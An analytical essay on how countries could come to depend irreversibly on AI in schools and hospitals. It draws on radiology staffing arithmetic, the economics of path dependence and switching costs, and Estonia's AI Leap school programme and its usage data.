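# Irreversible national dependence on AI in education and healthcare

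## What it would mean for a school or health system to depend on AI irreversibly

A country depends irreversibly on AI in education or healthcare when its schools or hospitals can no longer deliver their minimum service without it, and regaining that ability would cost more or take longer than any government would accept. Schools use AI to plan lessons, mark work and tutor pupils. Hospitals use it to read scans, write up consultations and sort patients by urgency. A school or hospital can stop most of these uses fairly easily as long as it keeps the people who did the work before. The worry is that it will lose those people, the training places and the working habits one by one, each for a reason that looks sensible at the time.

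### Use, lock-in, dependence, irreversibility

A school or health system can use AI widely without depending on it. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* found that 75% of British radiology departments use AI. More than half of departments use it to help interpret images, but nearly three quarters of those report no effect on their workload. Without the software, radiologists would presumably read scans at about the same speed. Likewise, a school where every teacher drafts worksheets with a chatbot could still teach tomorrow's lesson from the textbook.

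Supplier lock-in means being tied to one AI company by switching costs, which are everything an organisation would spend or lose by moving to another. A school district might keep five years of pupils' tutoring histories in a format that only one company's software can read. A hospital might have connected one firm's note-writing software so closely to its patient records that a rival product would need a year of fitting and retraining. Both are tied to their supplier, but the teachers could still teach and the doctors could still type their own notes without AI.

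A school or health system depends on AI if losing it would interrupt the system's minimum service for longer than the system can tolerate. A fallback prevents this dependence. It consists of the staff, skills, materials and procedures that let a service continue when AI is unavailable. For example, a school with no physics teacher might use an AI tutor to teach the subject in a room supervised by an adult who knows no physics. If the tutor became unavailable in March, pupils sitting exams in June would have nobody to teach them. A hospital would be similarly dependent if AI alone read its emergency scans overnight, with no radiologist on call. Either institution might be able to switch suppliers in an afternoon, so it can depend on AI without being locked in to one supplier.

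Dependence is practically irreversible when returning to work without AI is still legal and possible, but would cost more or take longer than any government would accept. The school above can advertise for a physics teacher, but few people will apply if the country closed its physics teacher-training courses ten years earlier because AI tutors were doing the job. A health service that stopped training radiologists would face the same shortage for longer.

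In finance, *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) classifies a firm's AI systems as substitutable (another model or supplier would do), degradable (the firm could fall back on a reduced or non-AI method) or irreducible (neither is available). It treats vital systems of the first two kinds alike, which is reasonable for a bank that wants to survive the failure of one vendor but too lenient for a country. If a government wants to stop using AI for a task altogether, for example because the available models turn out to share a fault, a second supplier doesn't help.

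### The restoration-time test

A service is dependent on AI if restoring its minimum service without AI would take longer than the longest interruption it can bear.

Continuity planners already work with most of this. ISO 22301, the international standard for business continuity, uses the term "maximum tolerable period of disruption", which Mid Sussex District Council's *Business Continuity Policy Appendix A* defines as the time it takes for the harm from a missing service to become unacceptable. The council's glossary also has a term for the minimum acceptable level of service during a disruption. For US federal computer systems, NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* compares the tolerable downtime of a process with the time allowed for recovering the system behind it, and warns planners to include the time needed to clear the backlog. British banks set "impact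 tolerances" for their important services. *Impact tolerances*, from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises them, tells banks to assume that a disruption will occur and to ignore its cause and probability. This approach is useful here because people can argue endlessly about whether a supplier would ever cut a country off. The PRA also wants the tolerance to hold at peak times, which for a school would mean exam season.

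These schemes mostly concern how soon a service or its failed system can recover by any means, whereas the test concerns how soon the service could resume without AI. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a law article on interrupting AI systems, reports that existing continuity rules set recovery objectives but that none requires the ability to deliver the service without AI.

Radiology is a useful worked example because England has published limits on how long scan reports may take. NHS England's *Diagnostic imaging reporting turnaround times* (2023) allows under four hours for CT and MRI scans of emergency patients and three days for outpatients on the fast cancer pathway, with an overall maximum of 28 days. In December 2025, a health minister confirmed that the 28-day limit still applies to every provider (answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2025).

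In an invented example, a department has 20 readers who each report 50 scans a day, enough to cover the 1,000 that arrive daily. Of these, 400 need a report within hours or days and 600 are routine. The department brings in AI that reports half the scans and gives up ten readers over some years, and then the AI stops working.

The ten remaining readers can report 500 scans a day. They do the 400 urgent ones first, which leaves time for 100 of the 600 routine ones, taken in order of arrival, so the queue grows by 500 a day. They need six days to clear one day's routine scans, so after *d* days they have only reached the scans taken on day *d*/6, and the oldest unread scan has waited 5*d*/6 days. That wait passes 28 days on about day 34. The department can therefore bear an interruption of at most 34 days, and its fallback determines whether it is dependent on AI.

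| Fallback (invented, apart from the five years and the four hours) | Time to restore service | Longest bearable interruption | Dependent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing contract with outside readers for 600 scans a day | 14 days | 34 days | No |
| Hiring ten radiologists from other hospitals | 6 months | 34 days | Yes |
| Training ten new radiologists from junior doctors | 5 years or more | 34 days | Yes, and irreversibly in practice |
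| Rebuilding a night rota, where AI alone had read emergency scans overnight | 2 weeks | 4 hours | Yes |

Even the department that passes has 7,000 unread scans by day 14. It reports 1,100 scans a day while 1,000 new ones arrive, so clearing the backlog takes another 70 days. It passes because no scan waits longer than about 12 days. The last row shows that the outcome also depends heavily on which work the department handed over. Ten readers are enough to protect the urgent scans during the day, but they can't do so overnight if none of them is on call.

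The result also depends on the definition of minimum service. If ministers would accept a 60-day wait for routine reports, the longest tolerable interruption rises to 72 days. No technical fact determines what wait is acceptable, so a government that wants to deny it has become dependent can always lower the minimum.

The options in the first two rows work for one department but may fail for a whole country. If every department lost its AI in the same week, they would all call the same outside readers, and hiring from another hospital would only move the shortage there. Departments already lack spare capacity. The Royal College of Radiologists puts the shortfall of consultants at 32%, or 2,313 full-time posts, and departments spent £362 million in 2025 on outsourcing, extra in-house sessions and temporary doctors. A national system can therefore be dependent on AI even when each hospital's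 own plan looks sound.

A hospital can come to depend on AI irreversibly without dismissing anyone. In 2025, 38% of British radiology departments went through a recruitment freeze, and the Royal College of Radiologists expects more than a fifth of consultants to retire by 2030. AI could cover the posts that nobody fills. At first, if a hospital that never had enough people to read scans lost the AI, it would only return to its old shortage. The loss would leave it worse off than before once doctors had begun ordering more scans because reports came back quickly, or once the hospital had cut its training posts.

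### What becomes hard to undo

Contracts and data are the easiest to recover. A government can usually serve notice, export its files and run a new tender within months, or perhaps a year or two if the records are in a closed format. The supplier knows what leaving would cost and can raise its price accordingly, which economists call hold-up. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, makes switching cheaper but doesn't help a school that has no physics teacher.

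A workforce can lose skills in two ways. Deskilling happens when people lose a skill because a machine now does the task. Never-skilling happens when trainees never acquire the skill because AI did the task throughout their training. Researchers have begun to measure both. A deskilled radiologist can probably recover with months of supervised practice, but a never-skilled one has to learn the work from the start, from somebody who still knows it. Some loss is harmless. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, points out that CT and MRI scanning made some of the skills for reading conventional X-rays less important, but cautions that nobody can safely delegate a task without understanding it well enough to notice the machine's mistakes.

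Staffing levels and training places take longest to rebuild. Medical school takes four to six years, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *School students* page. Prospects' careers guide *Clinical radiologist* lists two years of foundation training after that, then five years of radiology. A school-leaver who starts today will therefore read scans independently in eleven to thirteen years. Economic modelling for the College found that 10% more training places would close half the present shortfall after ten years, if productivity also rises by 1.9% a year. Rebuilding also starts slowly because the people who left are the ones who would have done the teaching. Four fifths of the doctors who run radiology departments already say that staff shortages harm training.

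A school system can replace new teachers faster than experienced ones. In England, a school-leaver can qualify as a teacher in about four years and a graduate in one. But heads of department, examiners and teacher trainers have usually spent a decade or two in classrooms, and replacing a profession at every level of experience takes roughly a full career.

A ministry can rewrite its rules and curricula within months, but the changes are slow to take effect. Suppose it dropped essay-writing from the curriculum because AI can draft essays. Restoring it later would help a child who starts school the next year, but would do little for a sixteen-year-old who had already missed those lessons. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, describes this sort of change as a technology becoming infrastructure, which happens when others organise their work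 around it and cannot replace it without serious disruption.

Rules can also reduce how long an interruption a service can withstand. NHS England calls its 28-day limit a stepping stone towards tighter ones, such as two weeks, though it does not connect this with AI. But if AI made two-week reporting normal and the limit were then cut to two weeks, the hypothetical department would breach it on day 17 instead of day 34, with the same staff.

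### Why a legal right to withdraw is not enough

Suppose the contract lets the ministry leave at 90 days' notice without penalty. The ministry would then be free to stop, but the readers would be no quicker to replace and the patients no better able to wait. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the general point in a short passage on human dependence in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They argue that an organisation can keep its legal authority over a system, and physical access to it, and still find it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. They focus on whether delegation remains reversible in practice. They do not think the loss is inevitable, and they suggest independent fallbacks, retained expertise and tested changeover procedures to make stopping less disruptive. The passage presents no data, though the radiology arithmetic supports the same conclusion.

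Shelby is stricter about what may count as a fallback. It needs staff who can work without the AI and who practise often enough to stay competent. Where an organisation has let the manual process deteriorate, Shelby calls the fallback "fictional", even if it is still listed in the register. One of Shelby's examples is a firm that puts a chatbot in front of its contact centre and keeps the centre as the fallback. The temptation to shrink the centre is a greater danger there than the chatbot failing. A hospital that keeps ten extra readers for an emergency that has not yet come will face the same temptation at every budget round. Those readers provide option value, the worth of keeping a choice open, which does not appear as income in anybody's accounts.

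### Electricity and electronic records

Hospitals depend completely on electricity, and no government could accept the consequences of running them without it. This is irreversible dependence by the definitions above, yet almost nobody minds. Hospitals install batteries and generators, which NIST lists as standard precautions, and plan for power cuts as they plan for other losses. NHS England's *Business Continuity Management Toolkit* (2023) treats the cause of a disruption as usually immaterial, and reprints one London trust's list of hazards, which includes power cuts alongside failed servers, staff shortages and bankrupt suppliers. Electronic patient records are similar. Many clinicians complain about the software, but few want to go back to paper, which is now used mainly when the computers are down.

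A hospital that loses power can use a generator instead of returning to candles. Similarly, if its scan-reading AI fails, a second AI model on the hospital's own computers might take over, so the fallback need not be the old way of working. This weakens the case for preserving every manual skill, but AI failures can be harder to notice than power cuts. An AI system can drift into error while its reports still arrive on time and in the right format, a failure that Shelby calls silent degradation. A second model may also have the same blind spots as the first, and finding that out takes people who can read the scans themselves.

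Dependence alone is not a reason to keep AI out of a school or a hospital. It matters more who can interrupt the service, what fallback remains if they do, and who gains bargaining power in the meantime. Bargaining power depends largely on each side's outside option, which is what it can still get without the deal. If leaving its supplier would mean six months of unread scans, a ministry cannot easily refuse a price rise, while the supplier would lose only one customer among many. Dependence is one-directional when one side would lose much more than the other if the relationship ended.

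## Economic theory of commitments that are costly to undo

Economists have debated for forty years how a series of sensible choices can lead to an outcome that people would not have chosen and cannot easily reverse. Most of their examples are competitions between machines, such as rival keyboards or video recorders. The theory also applies to dependence on AI if "people working without AI" counts as one of the competing technologies, with its own training courses and supply of skilled workers.

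### How early choices harden

A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including trivial ones. The standard example, from David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), is the keyboard layout that Christopher Sholes devised to stop his typewriter jamming, which is still in use. By the 1890s other typewriter designs had avoided the jamming, but manufacturers were converging on QWERTY anyway.

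David attributes QWERTY's dominance to typists' training. Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its inventors adapted it to QWERTY machines. Offices then bought the machines that typists could use, and typists learned the layout that offices owned, so each choice of QWERTY made the next more likely. Retraining a typist who had memorised one layout was expensive, but manufacturers could change a keyboard at little cost, so they adapted their machines to the typists.

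An AI supplier can often copy a rival's features quickly, while a teacher who has only ever planned lessons with AI needs much longer to learn to plan without it. Lock-in to a particular supplier could therefore ease over the years while dependence on AI gets worse.

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (revised and published in 1989), modelled a choice between two technologies, A and B, that both improve as more people adopt them. Half the adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive in random order, and each chooses the technology worth more to them at the time. For someone who prefers B, A is worth *a* + *s* × (adopters of A) and B is worth *b* + *s* × (adopters of B), so that person chooses A once A's lead in adopters exceeds (*b* − *a*)/*s*.

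Suppose, using invented numbers, that a technology is worth 10 extra points to adopters who naturally prefer it, and 2 more to everyone for each earlier adopter. An adopter who prefers B will then choose A once A is more than five adopters ahead. Until then the lead rises and falls at random, but one technology is certain to get six ahead eventually, after 36 adoptions on average. From then on everybody chooses it, even if it is no better than the other.

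In this model, the timing of an intervention matters a great deal. When A is six adoptions ahead, a person who prefers B gains only 2 points by choosing A, so a 3-point subsidy for B would change their choice. After another 100 adoptions of A, the same person gains 202 points. Arthur concluded that small taxes and subsidies stop working once one technology has a large lead. He also showed that neither technology takes over the market when returns diminish. With hydroelectric power, for example, the good dam sites run out and the two technologies end up sharing the market.

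Unaided professional work probably has increasing returns. A radiology training scheme needs enough scans for trainees to read and enough consultants to supervise them, and it gets worse as both dwindle. *Path Dependence*, an entry in an encyclopedia of economic history, notes that railways rarely change their gauge unless neighbouring lines do too. A hospital that wants to go back to unaided reading has a similar problem, because it needs medical schools to produce the readers.

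### Do people really get stuck with something worse?

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak, a rival keyboard layout patented in the 1930s. David had cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on Dvorak paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis later found a copy of the Navy report and described it in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak and 18 on QWERTY, but calculated the two groups' starting speeds differently. They calculated that this difference alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. August Dvorak owned the patent and, according to a later investigator, ran the experiment himself.

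Earle Strong ran a more careful test of the Dvorak keyboard for the US government in the 1950s. Ten QWERTY typists who retrained on Dvorak for four hours a day took well over 25 days to regain their old speed. They then improved more slowly than a matched group who were given more practice on QWERTY.

Liebowitz and Margolis raised a wider challenge in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* by asking when a durable choice is a mistake. Many durable choices are harmless, and others turn out badly in ways nobody could have foreseen. They count a choice as a market failure only if a better option was known, or knowable, and feasible at the time. They think such cases are rare because anyone who sees the better option can profit from it.

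They illustrate this with one of Arthur's own tables, in which the first adopter earns 10 from A and 4 from B, but B pays more than A once enough people have adopted it. Arthur expects A to win. Liebowitz and Margolis treat A and B as two sites for a town, each with a landowner who can pay early settlers to come. With 100 settlers expected, the owner of A could profitably spend up to 1,450 to attract settlers and the owner of B up to 2,090, so B should win. They extend the argument to technologies that have owners.

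David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, replied that this test counts too few cases as failures. Liebowitz and Margolis see no failure when people keep what they have because switching would cost more than it gains. But some of that cost may result from an earlier choice that could have gone differently. David gives the example of the millennium bug, where programmers had to repair the code that existed, even if different code would have been easier to fix.

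Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger argument about keyboards, but it matters less for schools and hospitals, because a country can depend irreversibly on AI even when the AI is very good. Strong's typists also needed more than 100 hours to regain their original speed, and typing is a far simpler skill than reading scans. Liebowitz and Margolis rely on entrepreneurs to undo bad commitments for profit, but probably no one would profit from reopening a physics teacher-training course that the ministry had closed. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limit their finding of no empirical support to private markets and add that less is known outside them.

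### Cheap first, dear later

Software companies spend money to attract early customers and expect to earn it back later. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) traces switching costs to investments, such as equipment or time spent learning, that a buyer would have to repeat for a new seller.

A simple model of switching costs has two sellers and two periods, and neither seller can promise future prices. Suppose an AI tutor costs £20 per pupil per year to supply, and changing supplier costs the school £15 per pupil. In the second year, the school's supplier can charge just under £35 per pupil, because switching to a rival that charges £20 would cost the school £35 in total. Both sellers expect this, so they compete for the first-year contract until the price falls to £5. In general, the price is below the supply cost by the amount of the switching cost in the first period,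 and above it by the same amount in the second.

The school pays £40 over two years, which is what the service costs to supply, so in this simple version the school loses nothing. Farrell and Klemperer stress that this result easily fails. Buyers purchase too much at the low price and too little at the high one, and sellers often keep some of the later profit instead of returning it as an early discount. On balance, Farrell and Klemperer think switching costs are more likely to raise prices than lower them.

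The distortion could be worse for a school than for an ordinary customer. At a price of £5, the school might use the tutor in classes where it is worth only £10. If the price then rose to £35, the school would want to remove the tutor from those classes, but by then it may have let its teaching assistants go.

In this model, even a hospital with no radiologists left would pay a competitive price if it could switch suppliers at low cost and the suppliers kept competing. Its risk would come from events that affected all the suppliers at once.

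Few researchers have measured switching costs directly. Greenstein's study of US federal agencies buying mainframe computers in the 1970s is the closest to a ministry's situation among those Farrell and Klemperer survey. He found that agencies tended to buy again from their existing vendor, even after he controlled for other reasons that vendor might suit them.

A related problem, hold-up, arises when a buyer has sunk money into a relationship with one supplier. The classic treatments are Klein, Crawford and Alchian's *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978) and Williamson's *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). Suppose a hospital spends £2 million fitting its records and training its staff around one company's software, and only £500,000 of that work would be useful with another company's. At renewal the company can try to extract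 up to £1.5 million, since the hospital would lose that much by leaving. Klein, Crawford and Alchian call this sum an appropriable quasi-rent. Williamson argued that such investment changes the nature of the deal, because a hospital that first chose among many bidders negotiates its renewal with only one.

A hospital that expects hold-up may invest too little in making the software work, which is also a loss. Farrell and Klemperer note that it can be efficient to accept that hold-up will happen and pay the likely victim in advance. This is awkward for a ministry on an annual budget, because it may have spent this year's discount long before next year's bill arrives. Suppliers are also at risk, since a company that builds an AI tutor around one small country's curriculum has only one possible customer for it.

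### Learning too late

All of this would be manageable if governments could foresee the consequences of committing. Collingridge described why this is difficult in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and the problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but people don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, so much else relies on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

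David points out that the engineers who finished the first commercial QWERTY typewriters did not foresee touch-typing manuals, and that neither side in the contest between the Betamax and VHS video formats foresaw the importance of film rental. He thinks these people acted sensibly given what they knew, but did not consider the larger system that others would build around their work.

In radiology, the delay is about five years. If AI takes over the routine scans on which trainees learn, the full effect on their skill shows when they qualify. By then, several more cohorts are partway through the same training, and departments have arranged their rotas around the software. Collingridge recommended making choices that people could still correct after finding out they were wrong, rather than trying harder to predict.

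### What it is worth to keep a choice open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher showed that the flexibility to delay an irreversible decision has value. A government that leaves a valley wild this year can still develop it next year, but it can't undo the development. If it may learn more about the benefits of either choice in the meantime, comparing their expected benefits today understates the case for waiting, even for a government that doesn't mind risk. Dixit and Pindyck applied the same reasoning to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that can postpone an irreversible investment should require more than a minimal expected profit, because investing now gives up the option to wait.

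In an invented example, a ministry that adopts AI gains 10 in the first period. In the second, it either gains another 60, with probability 0.6, or loses 80, with probability 0.4, because the AI disappoints and the old staff have gone. The ministry could also adopt AI but pay 8 to keep a fallback, so that if the AI disappointed, it could stop using it at a cost of 15. Or it could wait, giving up the first-period gain, and decide in the second period.

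| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt irreversibly | 10 + 36 − 32 | 14 |
| Adopt with a fallback | 10 − 8 + 36 − 6 | 32 |
| Wait, if the outcome becomes known anyway | 0.6 × 60 | 36 |
| Wait, if only adopting reveals the outcome | 36 − 32 | 4 |

In the calculations, 36 and 32 are the second-period gain and loss, and 6 is the exit cost, each multiplied by its probability. A ministry that waits and learns the outcome adopts only if the outcome is good. If it learns nothing while waiting, it faces the same gamble one period later, without the first-period 10.

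The case for waiting depends almost entirely on whether a ministry can learn from others' experience. If there is an 87.5% chance that the outcome becomes known without the ministry adopting, waiting is worth 32, the same as adopting with a fallback. If the chance is lower, adopting with a fallback is better. A ministry with no fallback should be much more willing to wait, because waiting is better than irreversible adoption whenever the chance of learning from others is above about 31%.

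Some findings about AI in one country apply in others. If a model misses a certain kind of fracture in Denmark, it will probably miss it in Portugal. Findings about how a country's teachers and trainees change after ten years with AI are less transferable, and hardly anyone has ten years of experience yet. If every ministry waits for the others, nobody learns anything. Liebowitz and Margolis made a similar criticism of Arthur's table of adoption payoffs, in which later adopters do better and so everyone would rather go last.

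If a ministry adopts now and the outcome is bad, a fallback lets it leave at a cost of 15 instead of losing 80, which saves 65. The probability of a bad outcome is 0.4, so the expected saving is 26, and the fallback is worth having at any price below that, whether or not other countries' experience is informative. At the price of 8, it is worth having as long as the chance of a bad outcome is above about 12%. This assumes that the fallback staff stay in practice, since otherwise leaving would cost more than 15.

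David wanted governments to keep options open for longer than impatient buyers and sellers would like, and to improve the information people use to choose, without trying to pick winners themselves. He acknowledged that waiting also has disadvantages, which fall on the people alive now.

### The cost of waiting

Waiting for better evidence can do terrible harm. In a district with no radiologist, people with treatable cancers die while the ministry waits, and a fifteen-year-old whose school has no physics teacher cannot get that year back. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning applies to these losses as much as to the loss of a profession, because they are also irreversible.

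In the example, the first-period gain of 10 suits a country that already has a decent service, but the gain could be far larger where doctors are scarce. If it is above 14, adopting with a fallback is better than waiting, even if the country would learn everything by waiting. If it is above 32, even irreversible adoption is better than waiting for that information.

Commitment can also create some of the benefit. Teachers will put more effort into learning a system that they expect to last, publishers will write materials for it, and a supplier will adapt it to the local language. Farrell and Klemperer describe how a network can succeed because people expect it to. A ministry that stays ready to leave may therefore discourage them all from investing in the system.

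AI suppliers also make a version of this argument. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, runs OpenAI's programme for governments, OpenAI for Countries. In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne (2026) warns of a widening gap between what AI can do and what most countries do with it. He reports that a typical power user uses about seven times as much of the models' "thinking capabilities" as a typical user, and that some countries use three times as much per person as others. He argues that if the gap keeps growing, the countries that lag will fall behind in ways that are hard to reverse.

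This is a claim about path dependence, and it could be true. Organisations learn to use a technology by using it, and a health service that starts five years late will be short of people who know how to redesign a clinic around AI. But Osborne's figures measure use, and a country can use a lot of AI without treating more patients or teaching children more. He also finds that Vietnam and Pakistan are among the leading users of AI tools that carry out multi-step tasks, which suggests that a country without much money can quickly make up for a late start once it has access.

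OpenAI gains when governments adopt early, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. The argument supports adopting soon, but has no bearing on whether to keep a fallback. A ministry can put AI into every clinic this year and keep training radiologists. The objection about commitment is more relevant, since a fallback might make teachers and publishers reluctant to commit. In the example, though, their reluctance would have to cut the good outcome from 60 to below 30 before irreversible adoption became the better choice. Hospitals' backup generators offer some reassurance, since they don't seem to have made anyone delay buying electrical equipment.

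The argument for adopting AI quickly is strongest in countries that can least afford a fallback. A country with very few doctors cannot keep some in reserve, and building a fallback from nothing might cost more than the 26 it is worth. Such a country may be right to adopt AI anyway and accept that it will become dependent. It also has less to lose, at least at first. But this argument does not justify closing the few training places it already has, because keeping them costs little compared with starting them again.

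## National education programmes: what agreements and usage records show

Through its AI Leap programme (TI-Hüpe in Estonian), Estonia offered AI tools to almost every upper secondary school within a year of announcing the idea, then published figures on how many people used them. The programme's records so far give no sign that Estonian schools need AI to teach. They suggest that students use AI for schoolwork mainly outside the programme, where the education ministry has much less control.

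### How AI Leap began

Estonia announced AI Leap in February 2025. Euronews (2025) reported a plan to give popular chatbots to 20,000 students and 3,000 teachers starting that September, and to add vocational schools and another 38,000 students a year later. According to estonia.ee, the president's digital council and the education ministry developed the idea with entrepreneurs, including Taavet Hinrikus and Jaan Tallinn. The name recalls Tiger Leap, which put computers and internet access into every Estonian school in the 1990s.

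The government considered more than one supplier. In March 2025, Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025), a notice from the EU's information network on education, reported negotiations with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative* quoted an Anthropic executive in support. The student app eventually used ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's product for schools and universities, and teachers received premium accounts for both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

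Apolitical, a platform for public servants, puts the pilot year's budget at €4 million, split equally between the ministry and private partners such as the telecoms company Telia. That is about €160 for each student and teacher in the programme, including training. Markeviciute reports in *A technorealistic approach to AI literacy in Estonian schools* that the leading partners contribute €25,000, €50,000 or more than €100,000 each.

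Estonian teachers received their accounts in August 2025, but students had to wait until late January 2026. Schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in formal teaching until parliament changed the law in December 2025.

### An app that asks questions back

Apolitical reports that when a student requests an essay about Greek gods, the AI Leap app, which students know as Iti, asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time, whereas ordinary ChatGPT writes the essay. The foundation that runs the programme tests the app against 19 criteria written by Estonian educational psychologists. The criteria cover what a good tutor would do, such as getting students to explain their reasoning or catch their own mistakes. The app replies in Estonian except in language lessons, and OpenAI is not allowed to train its models on the conversations.

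These criteria make it easier for Estonia to change supplier. Much of what makes the app Estonian is a set of instructions and tests applied to someone else's model, and the foundation could use the same tests on a different model. The Institute of the Estonian Language has also begun to compare models on Estonian language, culture and safety. A ministry with its own tests can judge a rival product without relying on the seller's description.

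Teachers received training as well as accounts. GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, an interview with the foundation's head, Ivo Visak, describes two trained lead teachers in every school who run regular learning groups for their colleagues. Visak also said the foundation is working with the universities in Tartu and Tallinn to overhaul teacher training. That overhaul could take longer to undo than any other part of the programme. The foundation can switch off an app in a day, but several years of new teachers will already have learned to plan lessons the way their courses taught them.

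### Invitations, accounts and use

Apolitical reports that by March 2026, 7,700 students had activated the app and just under half of them used it each week. These weekly users were under a fifth of the roughly 20,000 eligible students. *TI-hüpe programm 2025/26* (Visak, 2026) gives later figures for the ChatGPT accounts.

| ChatGPT accounts, May 2026 | Students | Teachers | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
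| Invited to open an account | 19,674 | 5,174 | – |
| Opened one | 12,417 (63% of those invited) | 3,895 (75%) | 80% |
| Used it during the month | 5,705 (46% of accounts) | 2,113 (54%) | 60% |
| Monthly users as a share of those invited | 29% | 41% | 48% |

The last row multiplies the shares above it. Student accounts grew by about 60% between March and May, but the programme missed its targets for both accounts and use. The May figures count anyone who used the app at least once in a month, which is a looser measure than weekly use.

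In the same month, OpenAI (2026) wrote that ChatGPT Edu "now reaches over 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers" in Estonia. The student figure is close to the number of invitations and about three and a half times the number of monthly users, so anyone judging dependence from such announcements would badly overestimate it.

Apolitical reports 3,523 weekly teacher users in March, but that is about the total number of teachers who had activated an account. The weekly count may include some teachers twice, once for ChatGPT and once for Gemini.

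Students did not much like the app. Visak reports that 182 students surveyed in spring gave it an average satisfaction score of 3.07, against a target of 4.2. Only 20% would recommend it, and the recommendation score of −27.5 implies that nearly half were lukewarm at best or would advise against it. Some praised it for acting like an assistant teacher, while others complained that it asked too many questions or that ordinary ChatGPT was better. The sample is small, and students with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer.

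Teachers gave a similar account. For a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, *TI-Hüppe programmi rakendumine gümnaasiumi matemaatikaõpetajate praktikas*, Kivi (2026) interviewed seven mathematics teachers in March and April 2026. They reported that students had accounts but rarely used the app, because a free chatbot gave them the solution faster. None of the seven taught in Tallinn, and the sample is too small to represent the profession, but their explanation fits the usage figures.

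A student intern at the foundation, who initially distrusted AI, interviewed 22 students and 11 teachers in five schools. The results appeared as *Tehisaru* (2026) in the teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht. Use of the app varied widely between schools, and in some, people did not know how to create an account or change a password. Some students liked that the app made them think, while others found this irritating.

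Apolitical reports that the foundation does not regard more use as a goal in itself, and an app that makes students work harder will probably always lose some of them to one that doesn't. Low use is therefore weak evidence about the app's quality, but it is better evidence about dependence, because a school can hardly depend on an app that most of its students don't use.

### Chatbots outside the programme

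Estonian students were using AI well before the state offered it to them. In early 2024, 90% of upper secondary students had used it for studying, according to a survey by Granström and Oppi cited in Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026). Ten months later, 47% of teachers had never used it at work. By spring 2026, 95% of nearly 800 teachers surveyed by the programme had used it at work. Most used ChatGPT, and a third also used Gemini.

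The teachers in the intern's interviews used AI mainly to prepare materials, away from pupils, and less in lessons. Visak reports that teachers save an average of 1.8 hours a week. Across 5,000 teachers that would be 9,000 hours, roughly the working time of 250 full-time staff on a 35-hour week. If teachers spend those hours on their pupils, or go home earlier, they would lose little more than that time if AI became unavailable. But if a future government cut 250 posts because AI had made them unnecessary, the remaining teachers could no longer absorb the loss of AI. The saving is also the teachers' own estimate, so it is weak evidence for cutting posts.

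One teacher in Kivi's interviews lets students ask their phones for hints when there isn't time to reach everyone in the room. This is a small example of how AI can begin to fill a gap in staffing. It seems sensible, but it would become a dependence if the school planned around it, for example by making classes so large that no teacher could help everyone who got stuck.

AI has also changed how teachers set and mark work. Visak's surveys asked teachers what they had changed, in November and December 2025 and again in April and May 2026.

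| Change teachers reported | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed homework because of AI | 66% | 71% |
| Directed students to AI applications | 64% | 68% |
| Changed how they give feedback | 43% | 48% |
| Changed their system of assessment | 29% | 31% |

Two thirds of teachers had already changed their homework when the only students with the national app were the roughly 900 who tested it that autumn. The teachers must have been reacting mostly to other chatbots. One mathematics teacher in Kivi's study saw no point in setting homework any more and trusted only tests taken in class. Others described students copying whole solutions they could not explain, sometimes using methods that Estonian schools don't teach.

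Dependence in Estonia is therefore more likely to form through chatbots that students use outside the state programme than through the programme itself. If the ministry cancelled its app, most students would carry on with the chatbots they already use. The ministry can decide how long its own contract lasts, but it has no contract covering students' free accounts. It also cannot make an outside supplier keep a free service running, or require that service to ask students a question before giving them the answer.

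This is also the best argument for the programme. Visak told GovInsider that if Estonia did not steer the use of AI in schools, the market and private companies would. Teachers who understand what a chatbot can do can better design work that students must do themselves. An app that withholds the answer may protect skills that an ordinary chatbot would erode, but this needs to be tested in experiments.

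One drawback of the programme is that it gives official approval to a product that many students already use in a version that demands less of them. 68% of teachers now direct students to some kind of AI application. Teenagers who learn from school that AI belongs in studying may well do most of their studying with the quicker, free version. The usage figures cannot separate this effect from growth that would have happened anyway.

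### Could Estonian schools teach without it?

Estonia has accidentally run something close to the restoration-time test. Because the law changed late, schools taught the whole autumn term of 2025 before students received the app. In May 2026, 154 of the country's 156 upper secondary schools had joined the programme, but only 130 had signed the contract for the student app, and the schools that had not signed continued teaching.

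The restoration time for the app is close to zero, because teachers are still in their posts and students can still learn from them. Students seem to see it the same way. The programme and two youth organisations held discussions with 950 students in 18 schools, and the point students made most often was that AI cannot replace teachers or classmates, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Noored tahavad tehisaru kasutamiseks selgeid kokkuleppeid* (2026).

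An interruption to every chatbot at once would be a harder test, because it would also affect how teachers prepare lessons. Most teachers planned without AI until a year or two ago and could presumably do so again, but a teacher who qualifies in 2030 may never have done it.

Some of the schools' new practices, such as marking a student's conversation with a chatbot, would also no longer make sense. Teachers could change those within a term.

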